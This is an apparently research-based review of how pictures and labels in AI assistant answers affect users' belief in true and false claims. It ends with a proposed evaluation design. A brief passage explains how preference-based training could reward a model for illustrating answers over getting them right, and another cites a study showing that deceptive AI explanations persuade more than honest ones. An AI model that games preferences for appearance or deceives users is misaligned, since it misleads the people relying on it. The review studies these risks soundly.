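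The closest evidence is a 2023 experiment on invented film remakes. In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) told 436 people about remakes that didn't exist, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. Some of the descriptions came with a deepfake clip from the supposed film. On average, 49% of people reported a memory of the fake remakes, and the clips were no more effective than the descriptions alone. This result is more striking because the researchers counted even having heard of a film or seen clips of it as a memory, which should have favoured the deepfakes, since anyone shown one had just seen a clip.

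Those clips were probative in the sense used here, since real footage of Smith in the role would be strong evidence that the film existed. Such video can also have a strong effect. Murphy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some people saw a doctored video of another participant cheating at a gambling task. Those who saw it were three times as likely to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating as those who had only heard that such a video existed.

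Most recent research on AI-generated video has not tested whether adding video to text makes people believe the text more. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), 973 people watched silent clips and said whether they thought each was AI-generated, how certain they were and whether they would share it, but they did not judge whether any claim was true. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) measured belief before and after a twelve-minute health video, but it compared two AI-generated presenters with the same script, so it tested the choice of presenter rather than the effect of adding video.

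For now, the photo experiments are the best available guide to how video affects belief. Video could have a larger effect than photos, because footage might make an unfamiliar subject easier to imagine. But footage also takes longer to watch, and photos made less difference when people took longer to answer, so the effect could instead be smaller.

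## Judging AI-generated pictures and the labels on them

An assistant that searches the web can only use the photos it finds, which may show the wrong thing or seem to contradict the claim. Some photos in the earlier experiments lowered belief. An assistant that generates its own pictures can avoid these problems because it can illustrate whatever its text describes, including an event that never happened. Generated pictures might therefore be more persuasive than found ones. Companies and lawmakers have mostly responded with labels, hoping that people who know how a picture was made will judge correctly how much to trust it.

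### Realistic pictures beside false headlines

In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu tested 212 people in the United States. They collected 20 photo-like pictures made with the image generator Midjourney and wrote a false news headline to match each one. Another 20 headlines were true and came with real photos. The headlines were about animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena. The researchers avoided politics and health, where people often already have firm opinions.

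Participants first saw each picture alone and rated how surprising and how realistic it was. Then the headline appeared, and they rated how much evidence the picture gave for it. Afterwards, they went through all 40 pairs again and rated their belief in each headline from 0 ("definitely false") to 10 ("definitely true").

People believed a false headline more if they had rated its picture as realistic (b = 0.36) or as strong evidence (b = 0.29). Here b is how many extra points of belief went with each extra point on that rating, when the other ratings were equal. Someone who rated a picture 8 on both qualities would be expected to believe its headline 3.25 points more than someone who rated it 3 on both. How surprising the picture seemed made no difference.

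A gap of 3.25 points is large, but the pictures may not have caused it. Guo and colleagues relied on each participant's own ratings of realism, which depend on more than the picture. They didn't show the same headline with a realistic picture to some people and a crude one to others. Suppose a picture shows a bear asleep in a supermarket. Someone who thinks bears do wander into supermarkets will probably find the picture more realistic and also believe the headline more, even if the picture doesn't influence their belief. Asking about realism before showing the headline doesn't solve this, because the picture already shows the event.

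The design also leaves out two comparisons that matter for assistants. Every headline had a picture when people first judged it, so the experiment can't show whether AI-generated pictures made people believe headlines more than they would have without a picture. It also can't show whether AI-generated pictures are more or less persuasive than photographs, because the AI-generated pictures all came with false headlines and the real photos all came with true ones.

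Another study, *Detection and Spill-Over Effects of AI-Generated Images in Political Messages*, found no sign that people's reactions to an AI-generated picture depended on how much it looked like evidence. In its two preregistered experiments, 890 German-speaking people saw posts by invented campaign groups with real photos or AI-generated pictures. Perhaps people judge a campaign group's appeal by whether they agree with it, but judge a headline about a strange event by whether they think the event happened.

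### Correcting the false headlines

Guo and colleagues then told participants which headlines were true and which were false, and asked them to rate the headlines again using that information. Average belief in the false headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13. Neither a picture's realism nor its apparent strength as evidence was significantly related to belief after the correction, or to how well participants remembered the correction a week later.

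This result is easy to overinterpret because the analysis compared people who had initially believed a headline equally, which removes any influence the picture had already had on that first belief. Each additional point of initial belief was still associated with 0.17 points more belief after the correction. The 3.25-point gap between a convincing and an unconvincing picture would therefore shrink to a small gap of just over half a point.

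The corrections and the later ratings also came without pictures. In a conversation with an assistant, the wrong picture stays above the correction, and a user who scrolls up will see it again. This experiment did not test how well a correction works when users can still see the wrong picture.

### Labels on misleading pictures

The simplest label states that AI made the picture. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested this label and several others on 7,579 Americans. They collected their data in late 2023, so the pictures came from now-outdated image generators. Each person saw one social media post with a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-generated and misleading, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

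In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In the second, the strongest label, which warned that the picture was AI-generated and could mislead people, lowered belief by 0.34.

An assistant can hardly use that stronger warning, because it would have to identify which pictures are misleading, and if it could detect that its answer was wrong, it could correct the answer instead. It can always attach the plain label, which only requires identifying the pictures it generated.

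Because every post in these experiments was false, any label that made people more suspicious would have looked like a success. An experiment that also includes true claims can show whether labels help people tell true from false.

### Labels on true and false claims

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, run in April 2025 with 1,354 people, about half in the United States and half in the European Union. Each person judged 24 posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made picture. One false post, with an AI-generated picture of the scene, claimed that a mob of migrants had stormed a hospital in Birmingham. One true post, also with an AI-generated picture, announced that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*.

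One group saw no labels, and another saw the words "AI-Generated" on every AI-generated picture and no others. For the third group, the researchers mislabeled one in three pictures, either leaving the label off a generated picture or putting it on a human-made one. The main analysis compared the group without labels with the other two groups combined.

The researchers report these effects as coefficients from a statistical model. Converted to percentage points for a typical participant and post, they are roughly as follows:

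| Picture and claim | Change in "true" answers when people saw labels |
|---|---|
| AI-generated picture, false claim | Down 3 points |
| AI-generated picture, true claim | Down 5 points |
| Human-made picture, false claim | Up 3 points |
| Human-made picture, true claim | No significant change |

Labels led people to believe slightly fewer false claims with AI-generated pictures. But people also believed fewer true claims with generated pictures and more false claims with camera photos. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Discrimination (d′) was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a barely significant difference (p = .046). Response bias, the general tendency to judge claims true or false, didn't change significantly because the labels lowered belief in some posts and raised it in others.

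Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people took the label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true. In this experiment the label did not indicate whether a claim was true, because exactly half of the AI-generated pictures came with true claims. The habit may be more sensible on real social media. When the researchers looked on fact-checking sites for true posts with realistic AI-generated pictures, they found too few and had to rewrite the captions of false ones.

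The habit would serve an assistant's users badly. An assistant that generates pictures for its answers does so whether the answers are right or wrong, so the label doesn't help users tell them apart. Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims, 90 of them true, and puts a labelled, generated picture beside each. If labels changed belief as much as they did in the experiment, the average user would accept 0.3 fewer false claims and 4.5 fewer true ones.

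The real loss might well be smaller. The researchers told participants to identify false posts, and people leaned strongly towards answering "false" with or without labels (c = 0.47). Participants may also have wondered why a true news story would need a made-up picture, or have disliked AI-made material in general. People who ask an assistant a question have already chosen to read AI-written text, and an illustration made by the same system may seem unremarkable to them.

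Correct labels didn't settle people's doubts about the pictures either. Of those who saw only correct labels, 67% said they had noticed unlabelled AI-generated pictures, although there were none, and 49% thought some human-made pictures had been labelled by mistake. The questions may have suggested these errors to them. Even so, 76% of the people who had seen labels, correct or not, wanted them on real platforms.

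### Trust in unlabelled pictures

The rise in belief in false claims with human-made pictures is a spillover, in which labels on some items change how people judge the rest. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan looked for this effect in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, a study of 877 Instagram users in Germany, also run in April 2025. Each person saw 12 posts, six with real news photos and six with pictures that AI had made or altered. In two of the three groups, half of the AI pictures had a label. Participants judged whether the event in each picture had actually taken place.

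An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the event by 0.27 standard deviations, or about nine points on a scale from 0 to 100. A "Misleading" label had almost exactly the same effect. People who had seen labels believed the unlabelled pictures slightly more, by 0.057 standard deviations, or two points.

That spillover may have done more good than harm. It was significant for the real photos, where believing more was correct, but not for the AI pictures without a label. However, the difference between the two was not significant, and the researchers say the experiment was too small to settle this. Höltervennhoff and colleagues paired their human-made pictures with false claims as well as true ones, so the same kind of trust misled their participants.

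Assistants that mix found and generated pictures on one page could easily produce this spillover. The generated pictures would be labelled, and readers might assume the others had been checked. But an assistant can identify with certainty only the pictures it made itself, and some of those it finds on the web will also be AI-generated. Other companies' labels don't reliably identify these. In an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube cited in *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), researchers uploaded AI-generated material that contained the standard hidden signals of its origin, and only 61% of the uploads received a label.

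The effect of a label may depend on whether every picture has one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts and attributed the same human-written texts either to a person or to AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human-written and AI-written texts. If pictures work the same way, labels would have the most influence on pages where only some pictures have them. Photos have likewise had their clearest effect on belief when only some claims have them.

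### Pictures that people have seen before

Repeating a picture makes it seem more genuine, much as repeating a claim makes it seem truer. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, showed people real photos and AI-generated images. Later, the participants saw these images again, mixed with new ones, and judged how credible each was. They found the repeated images more credible, whether real or AI-generated. As the title indicates, the journal approved the study's plan before the researchers had results, a good safeguard against selective reporting. The abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect.

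Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media* also reports that the repetition effect was stronger among sceptics, the people who generally rated images as less credible. If the researchers measured scepticism with ratings they also used to calculate the repetition effect, this difference may be partly an artefact, like the apparent link between scepticism and photo effects in King-Nyberg's experiments.

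The participants judged whether a picture showed something real, not whether a claim attached to it was true, and a real picture can accompany a false claim. For example, someone who has seen the photo of a glass thermometer five times may be surer, correctly, that it shows a real thermometer, but they will have learned nothing about whether the metal inside is magnesium.

Whether a picture is a photograph and whether the claim is true are much harder to judge separately when the picture shows a realistic scene, such as the technician filling a thermometer from a flask marked "magnesium". If seeing the scene repeatedly convinces people that it is a photograph, they have a reason to believe the claim as well. An assistant might cause this by showing the same generated scene whenever the subject comes up, but no experiment here has tested whether people who come to believe the picture is real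 also come to believe the claim.

### Pictures made to fit a claim

An image generator can illustrate a false claim just as well as a true one, so a generated picture should not change a reader's confidence in the claim, however good it looks. A fitting photo found by searching is some evidence for the claim, as long as searches find such photos less often for false claims than for true ones.

It is unclear whether pictures are more persuasive when they fit the headline more closely. Guo and colleagues used an AI model to score how many of the words in each headline were depicted in its picture. Higher scores were not associated with more belief, but the estimate was imprecise because there were only 20 false headlines. They had also written the headlines to match the pictures, so all the pictures probably fit well.

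A label on a realistic picture gives readers the fact they most need, that no camera recorded the event. They then have a reason not to treat the technician and the flask as independent evidence. The label experiments suggest that many readers follow this reasoning only partly. In the second experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, labels lowered the credibility of the picture by 0.34 standard deviations but belief in its claim by only 0.25. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, also measured credibility and belief separately, with 1,018 people in the Netherlands. They tested AI labels, fact-checkers' labels and notes written by other users on false pictures about climate change and immigration, and concluded that labelling had limited impact overall.

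Diagrams pose a different problem, because readers need to know where the information in them came from. In the drawing with the bulb labelled "magnesium", readers can't tell from the "AI-generated" label whether the assistant looked that word up or copied it from its own text. A human illustrator working from the same text would have made the same mistake, and the drawing would have had no warning label.

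Labels are least suited to pictures that give no evidence for a claim. If a picture of a thermometer raises belief by making the claim easier to imagine, it should do so whether a camera or a computer made it, even if readers know which. A label might still lower belief, but by making readers suspicious of true and false claims alike. The two effects could cancel out on average, and an evaluator who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the label had solved the problem, because some readers would still believe claims due to the picture while others rejected them due to the label.

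To measure how much of a picture's effect a label removes, researchers need to show the same claim alone, with an unlabelled picture and with a labelled one. None of the label experiments by Wittenberg, Höltervennhoff and Pawelczyk and their colleagues included the claim alone. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (2026) reports a study of 1,494 Americans that had all three conditions, but it measured support for climate action rather than belief in a claim.

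The work closest to the problem is a master's thesis in psychology, *The influence of incorrectly labelled AI-generated images on subjective feelings of truth* (Grubbs, 2025). Grubbs ran three experiments on how true statements felt to people, and how well people remembered them, when the statements came with pictures labelled "AI-generated". The title indicates that the labels were wrong, which is useful because it lets a researcher use ordinary photos and change only what people believe about their origin. The abstract gives the aim of the experiments but no results, so anyone who plans to label an assistant's nonprobative pictures would need to read the full text first.

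## Estimating how much pictures would mislead an assistant's users

The experiments described so far used trivia claims, articles, headlines and social media posts. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that adds nonprobative pictures to an AI assistant's answers and measures whether users believe those answers more. Any estimate for assistants must therefore be inferred from the photo experiments and research on how much people trust assistants.

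The closest evidence comes from *Towards a Multimodal Document-grounded Conversational AI System for Education* (Taneja, Singh and Goel, 2025), which compared an illustrated assistant with a text-only one. Thirty graduate students solved two problems on paper, with 20 minutes for each. They could question the text-only assistant during the first problem and the illustrated one during the second. The illustrated assistant took its pictures from the course textbook, and 58% of its answers contained one to five of them. Afterwards, 20 students found the illustrated assistant more trustworthy and reliable, and three chose the text-only one. The students did not solve the problems significantly better with either assistant.

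The pictures may have had little to do with that result. In the illustrated version, students could also click on a paragraph or picture to see its source in the textbook, and they gave this as their main reason for trusting it. All of them used it second, after practising with the text-only version. Many of the pictures were diagrams that explained the material, so they were not nonprobative, and the students compared two systems instead of judging particular claims. The study is a reason to expect people to trust an illustrated assistant more, but it can't be used to estimate the size of a truthiness effect.

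### How far people trust an assistant's answers

If users could easily spot an assistant's mistakes, it would hardly matter that a picture made an answer slightly more believable. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested whether users can spot mistakes with 5,151 American adults who use generative AI at least once a month. Each person looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either correct or wrong, for at least 30 seconds. The answer was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug called labetalol. The mistakes were advising people to water the plant every day, multiplying force by mass instead of dividing, and giving a starting dose of 500 milligrams instead of 100.

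On a scale from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"), people rated the correct answers 3.78 on average and the wrong ones 3.63, a difference of d = 0.16. If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone who saw a correct answer would give a higher rating than someone who saw a wrong one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Trust in the wrong answers fell sharply when the researchers revealed which ones they were, so people evidently cared about accuracy but could barely detect it.

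This probably understates what users can do. Each person rated only one answer, so differences in how generously people rate add noise to the comparison. They were also reading someone else's question and had no reason to look anything up.

Some of the screenshots also showed how confident the chatbot was, which the researchers varied independently of whether the answer was right. Among people who saw a confidence level, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. The gap between correct and wrong answers in the same group was also about 0.15 points, so the displayed confidence affected people's judgments about as much as accuracy did.

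Citations can also raise trust without good reason. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. For some participants, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions. The data come from March 2024, so the model is long out of date.

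Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. Their regression gives a rise of 0.39 points for valid citations and only about 0.13 for random ones, although the unadjusted averages suggest a rise nearer 0.26. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

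A larger, preregistered experiment gives firmer support. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Adding reference links raised trust, and it made no difference whether the links were valid or were broken or invented. But the effect was significant for only three of the nine search questions, those about inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs replaced by AI. People also trusted identical text less when they believed AI had written it than when they believed it was an ordinary search result.

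Few people check an assistant's answers. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants moved the mouse over a citation to see its address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, 81% said they had received a false or inaccurate answer in the past 30 days, but only 14 people said they always verified answers.

People don't necessarily check the answers that most need checking, either. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six questions, a chatbot that was wrong about three of them, and a button that opened a web search. Some participants still accepted wrong answers, and others doubted correct ones. Whether they checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, rather than on the answer itself. Checking can also be slow when the source is not text. *Auditing the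 Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) points out that a reader can search a cited web page in seconds but may have to watch minutes or hours of a cited video, and that unsupported claims look exactly like supported ones.

Yazan and colleagues also tested a warmer chatbot style, which resembles a nonprobative picture more closely than a citation does. The warmer chatbot gave the same information as the neutral one but added emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!". People who used it agreed with its wrong answers more often than people who used the neutral chatbot. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (2024) reported two earlier experiments, with 1,222 people in total, in which the same information seemed more credible in conversational form than on an encyclopedia page.

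None of these results can be used to estimate how much pictures would mislead an assistant's users, because a citation, unlike a photo of a thermometer, suggests that evidence exists. But together they make it hard to argue that users judge an answer only by its content.

### The preference for visual answers

People like visual answers. When Leviathan and colleagues compared Google's generated pages with ordinary formatted text, raters preferred the generated page in 82.8% of comparisons for prompts taken from a public site where people compare chatbots. They preferred it in 90.5% of comparisons for another set of prompts that mostly sought information. Raters saw finished pages, so they did not have to wait for them to generate, which could take a minute or more.

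Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, built a similar system and compared it with text answers from two models that are now outdated. Raters preferred the generated interface in 84% of comparisons with Claude 3.7 and 69% with GPT-4o. The advantage was much smaller when 76 people brought 380 questions of their own. They preferred the generated interface for 50.8% of these questions, preferred the text for 41.1%, and rated the rest as ties.

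Neither study measured whether the answers were accurate. Chen and colleagues asked raters about seven qualities, including usability, clarity and visual appeal, but not about accuracy. Google's published instructions from an early prototype tell the model to avoid "walls of text" and require it to verify factual claims by searching, but Leviathan and colleagues do not report how often the resulting pages were right.

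In the study by Chen and colleagues, 86.5% of raters' comments about credibility and professionalism favoured the generated interface, although many users acknowledged that both versions answered the question reasonably well. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to presentation and warn that a polished appearance could make people overconfident in answers that contain mistakes. The generated interfaces also had buttons, calculators and careful layouts, so it is unclear how much the pictures contributed.

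A preference like this becomes a problem if it alone guides training. Developers commonly collect people's choices between pairs of answers and reward the model for producing the kind that wins. Suppose that an illustrated answer beats an equally accurate plain one 83% of the time (odds of about 4.9 to 1), but a correct answer beats a wrong one that looks the same only 55% of the time (1.2 to 1). Leviathan and colleagues use Elo ratings, which assume that advantages combine by multiplying or dividing the odds. Under that assumption, an illustrated wrong answer would beat a plain correct one by about 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. Training on such choices would reward the model much more for illustrating its answers than for getting them right.

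The 55% comes from the experiment by Warren and colleagues, in which nobody compared two answers. Raters who could see both answers and had time to look things up would catch more mistakes. Neither of the two interface papers describes training a model on these preferences, and a developer can reward accuracy separately. The example only shows how strong the incentive could be without that separate reward.

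### From the laboratory to an assistant

The photo experiments differ from ordinary use of an assistant in several ways, and the differences do not all point in the same direction.

| | Photo experiments | Assistant | Likely change in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior trust | Trivia with no source, about half of it believed | Answers from a source that many users already trust | Smaller |
| Time to think | A few seconds for each claim | Anything from a glance to several minutes | Smaller for careful readers |
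| Familiarity | Mostly obscure facts | Often something the user does not know | Similar |
| Fit between picture and claim | Photos of the subject, some of which lowered belief | Pictures chosen or generated for the answer | Larger, unless users distrust generated pictures |
| Mix of plain and illustrated items | Usually half and half, minutes apart | Depends on the assistant, and may be days apart | Similar, smaller or absent |

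A picture can raise belief less when users already trust the assistant. The answer's text also accounts for much of the persuasion. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) found that false explanations written by GPT-3, by now a very old model, raised belief in false headlines more than a bare statement that the headline was true. A picture in an assistant's answer has to add to the effect of several paragraphs of reasons, while a photo beside a trivia claim appears without any.

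Pictures might mislead users less if those users take more time, since the gap between claims with and without photos was smaller for people who took longer to answer. But it would be unwise to count on this, because people in Warren and colleagues' experiment had to spend at least 30 seconds on a short answer and still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Li and Aral also found that people who trusted AI search results more spent less time evaluating them, so the most trusting users may have the least chance to notice a problem.

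People often ask an assistant about things they don't know, and photos have had more influence when the subject was unfamiliar. The trivia experiments may be a fairly good model for these questions, but they may overstate the effect for a question about something almost anyone can picture, such as a lamb roast.

A picture that helps people understand an unfamiliar subject could also raise trust by making them feel they understand it. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) found a similar effect in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* when they added AI-written explanations to charts showing how a machine learning model reached its decisions. Among 128 people, the explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, and part of the rise in trust seemed to come from the rise in perceived understanding. Perceived understanding may differ from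 how well people actually understood the charts.

Pictures made to fit a claim could have a larger effect than the photos used in the laboratory. Some of King-Nyberg's photos matched their claims badly and lowered belief, which reduced the average effect. An assistant could avoid such pictures. In Google's prototype, the model writes its own request for each generated picture, so the picture will tend to suit the answer even when the answer is wrong. Realistic scenes could have even more influence because they look like evidence.

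Users may also trust an answer less if they suspect that its picture is artificial. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* reports that support for climate action fell when people suspected that AI had made the picture. Anyone using an assistant that generates pictures has good reason to suspect this. But someone can dislike a fake picture of a flood and still believe the text beside it.

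The mix of plain and illustrated answers is the hardest difference to assess. The photo effect has appeared when people saw some claims with photos and some without, and disappeared when every claim had one. ChatGPT illustrates some answers but not others, so its users see both kinds. However, laboratory participants saw claims with and without photos within minutes of each other, while a user might see plain and illustrated answers days apart. Nobody knows whether the contrast still affects belief when the answers are that far apart.

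Research on trust gives some reason to doubt this account's implication that an assistant could safely illustrate everything. Citations and a friendly style raised trust or agreement even though different groups of people saw the different versions. Those participants may have been comparing the answers with those of other chatbots they had used, and users of a fully illustrated assistant could do the same.

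A four-percentage-point increase in belief is a reasonable working assumption for answers that leave users unsure, though the effect can be larger, even for trivia. *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites a 2020 experiment by Newman's group whose result (F(1,313) = 29.15) converts to a d of about 0.3, somewhat more than the typical 0.2. Four points is too high for answers that users would have believed anyway.

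### What four percentage points would do

Suppose each answer makes one claim, which users either believe or don't, and pictures raise the share of answers they believe by four percentage points, for true and false answers alike. If an assistant gives 1,000 illustrated answers and 10% are false, users believe 36 more of the 900 true answers and 4 more of the 100 false ones than they would without pictures. If half are false, they believe 20 more true answers and 20 more false ones.

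Whether this is a good trade depends on what mistakes cost. Let q be the share of answers that are false, and let k be the number of times worse it is to believe a false answer than to miss a true one by not believing it. The pictures do net harm if

k > (1 − q) / q.

| Answers that are false | Extra true answers believed | Extra false answers believed | Pictures do net harm if a false belief costs more than |
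|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39.2 | 0.8 | 49 times a missed true answer |
| 10% | 36 | 4 | 9 times |
| 30% | 28 | 12 | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | The same as a missed true answer |

The formula does not include the four-point effect. If the real effect were two points, both columns of extra beliefs would halve and the last column would stay the same. The size of the effect determines how much is at stake, while the error rate and the losses determine whether the pictures help or harm. An evaluator who is unsure of the effect's size can therefore still learn a good deal from an assistant's error rate.

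For some subjects, believing a false answer is easily more than nine times as harmful as doubting a true one. Someone who wrongly believes that labetalol treatment starts at 500 milligrams could come to serious harm, while someone who doubts the correct figure of 100 will probably ask a pharmacist. The ratio is harder to guess for the snake plant, but the stakes are trivial, since believing bad advice may kill the plant and doubting good advice means looking it up again.

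The formula also holds only if pictures raise belief in true and false answers equally. Suppose they raised belief in false answers by six points and in true ones by three, perhaps because a generated scene made an invented event look real. At a 10% error rate, users would believe 27 more true answers and 6 more false ones, and the threshold would drop from 9 to 4.5.

### The ceiling on belief

A fixed shift in response bias, c, towards "true" is a more realistic assumption than a fixed rise of four percentage points, which is impossible if belief is already at 98%. Applying a shift of 0.10 means converting the share of answers believed into a position on the bell curve, adding 0.10 and converting back. This raises belief from 54%, the usual starting point in the trivia experiments, to 58%. It raises belief of 80% to 83%, and belief of 95% to only 96%. King-Nyberg's estimate that photos raise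 the odds of a "true" answer by 17% gives almost the same results.

If users believed 95% of an assistant's answers whether they were true or false, pictures would have about a quarter of the effect estimated in the first calculation. With 10% of answers false, users would believe about 9 more true answers and 1 more false one in every 1,000 answers, so the threshold for net harm would still be 9.

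The ceiling is less reassuring if users can partly tell true answers from false ones. If they believe 95% of the true answers but only 60% of the false ones, the same shift of 0.10 adds about one percentage point for true answers and nearly four for false ones. Belief in true answers has less room to rise because users already accept most of them. With the pictures, users believe about 9 more true answers and 4 more false ones, and the threshold for net harm falls from 9 to about 2.2.

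Experiments on trivia can't confirm these figures, because researchers chose claims that people would be unsure about. The early finding that photos had no significant effect on easy claims is consistent with a ceiling effect, but doesn't show exactly where the ceiling begins.

### Why uncertain answers matter most

If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a rise in users' belief in its answers from 54% to 58% brings their belief closer to the assistant's accuracy. A rise from 95% to 96% moves it slightly further away, because users already believed the answers too much.

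An average can hide both changes. For example, an assistant might give 800 routine answers, 98% of them right, and 200 uncertain ones, 60% of them right. Users who can't tell the two kinds apart might believe 85% of each. If pictures shifted c by 0.10, users would believe 87% of each.

| Answers | Number | Right | Believed without pictures | Believed with pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
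| Routine | 800 | 98% | 85% | 87% | Too little belief, but closer |
| Uncertain | 200 | 60% | 85% | 87% | Too much belief, and further off |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 85% | 87% | Too little belief, but closer |

The uncertain answers are a fifth of the total but include 80 of the 96 false ones, so they would account for five-sixths of the extra false beliefs. The bottom row doesn't show this, and on its own would suggest that the pictures had improved calibration. For the uncertain answers, the pictures do net harm if a false belief is more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed true one. For the routine answers, they do net harm only if it is more than 49 times as bad.

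Pictures can mislead users more when they recognise that an answer is doubtful, because a picture has the most influence in the middle of the belief scale. If users believed only 54% of the uncertain answers, pictures would raise this to 58%. Calibration would improve, since 60% of the answers are right, but two in every five of the extra beliefs would still be false, and the threshold would still be 1.5. In the example with 200 uncertain answers, users would believe 3.2 more false ones, compared with 1.8 if they had started at 85%.

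These conditions are likely to occur together. An assistant is more likely to be wrong about an obscure drug than about a common houseplant. The user is also less likely to know the answer or be able to picture the drug, and a mistake about the dose can do far more harm.

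## Testing an illustrated assistant

An evaluator could show people an assistant's own answers, with and without pictures, and record what they believe. The results would replace estimates based on trivia experiments. The experiment proposed here has two parts. In the first, each person sees a mix of plain and illustrated answers. In the second, each person uses either a plain or an illustrated version of the assistant throughout.

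### Collecting the answers

The evaluator first needs answers whose accuracy experts have checked, and suitable wrong answers are hard to find. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that chatbots had answered badly on a public comparison site. But newer models answered most of those questions correctly, so the researchers wrote five of their six questions themselves. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check answers that a model had extracted from news articles about conservation. The model had made no mistakes, so the team told it to write "plausible but incorrect answers".

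Wrong answers requested from a chatbot may be easier or harder to spot than its real mistakes. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, used wrong answers that they had requested from chatbots in late 2023 and early 2024. One credited Hearst Castle in California to an invented Italian immigrant who worked on it in secret and died penniless. A real mistake would probably be duller, such as naming the wrong architect. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, kept the model's real mistakes and chose puzzles so that 60% of its answers were right. The drawback is that the puzzles a model gets wrong may also be harder than those it gets right.

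A good compromise is to ask the assistant the same question many times, as Yazan and colleagues did to get both a right and a wrong answer. The share of right answers also shows which questions are routine for the assistant and which are uncertain. A workable set would have 112 answers, half right and half wrong, including plenty of right answers to uncertain questions. Each person would judge 56 of them and never see two answers to the same question. Experts should recheck the facts while the study runs, because one of Yazan and colleagues' answers, about which country has the most forest per person, went out of date soon after they finished.

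### Four versions of each answer

Each answer needs four versions with identical text:

| Version | In the thermometer answer | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| No picture | A blank space beside the text | Gives the starting level of belief |
| Unrelated picture | A photo of a bicycle | Tests whether any picture at all makes an answer more believable |
| Picture of the subject | A photo of a glass thermometer | Tests for the truthiness effect |
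| Generated scene | A technician filling the tube from a labelled flask | Tests a picture that looks like evidence |

The photo of the thermometer has to be the same whether the answer given is mercury or magnesium. The generated scene has to change with the text, so the flask beside the wrong answer is marked "magnesium", as it would be if the assistant had illustrated its own mistake. If the real assistant labels its generated pictures, the test versions should have the same label.

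Some pictures of the subject will reveal the right answer. To find them, the evaluator can ask one group of people to choose between the right and wrong answers after seeing only the question, and another group to choose after also seeing the picture. If the second group does better, the picture is probative and needs replacing.

### Measuring belief, confidence and checking

After each answer, participants should say whether its main claim is true or false and how sure they are, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. A general question about the assistant is worth asking at the end, but it can't replace these ratings. In an experiment described in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated the accuracy of ten statements one at a time and then the chatbot's overall reliability. Pictures could raise that overall rating even if they affected belief in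 the illustrated answers no more than in the plain ones.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice an AI system's mistakes. It recommends measuring four things separately: whether people doubt an answer, whether they try to check it, whether the check succeeds, and whether the answer affects their decision. Nearly all the studies reviewed measured the effect on decisions, but few measured doubt directly. The distinction matters for pictures because someone who no longer doubts an answer needs a different remedy from someone who doubts it but doesn't try to check it.

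Recording whether people check answers is better than asking them. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension that logged the pages people opened. Of their 199 participants, 82 consulted websites other than AI tools for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Only the other 54 varied from question to question, so a within-subjects comparison of whether people check would depend on about a quarter of the sample. Checking also takes time. Participants averaged 20 minutes for six questions and a survey, and at that pace 56 answers would take about three hours. Checking therefore belongs in the second part of the experiment, where each person can judge about ten answers.

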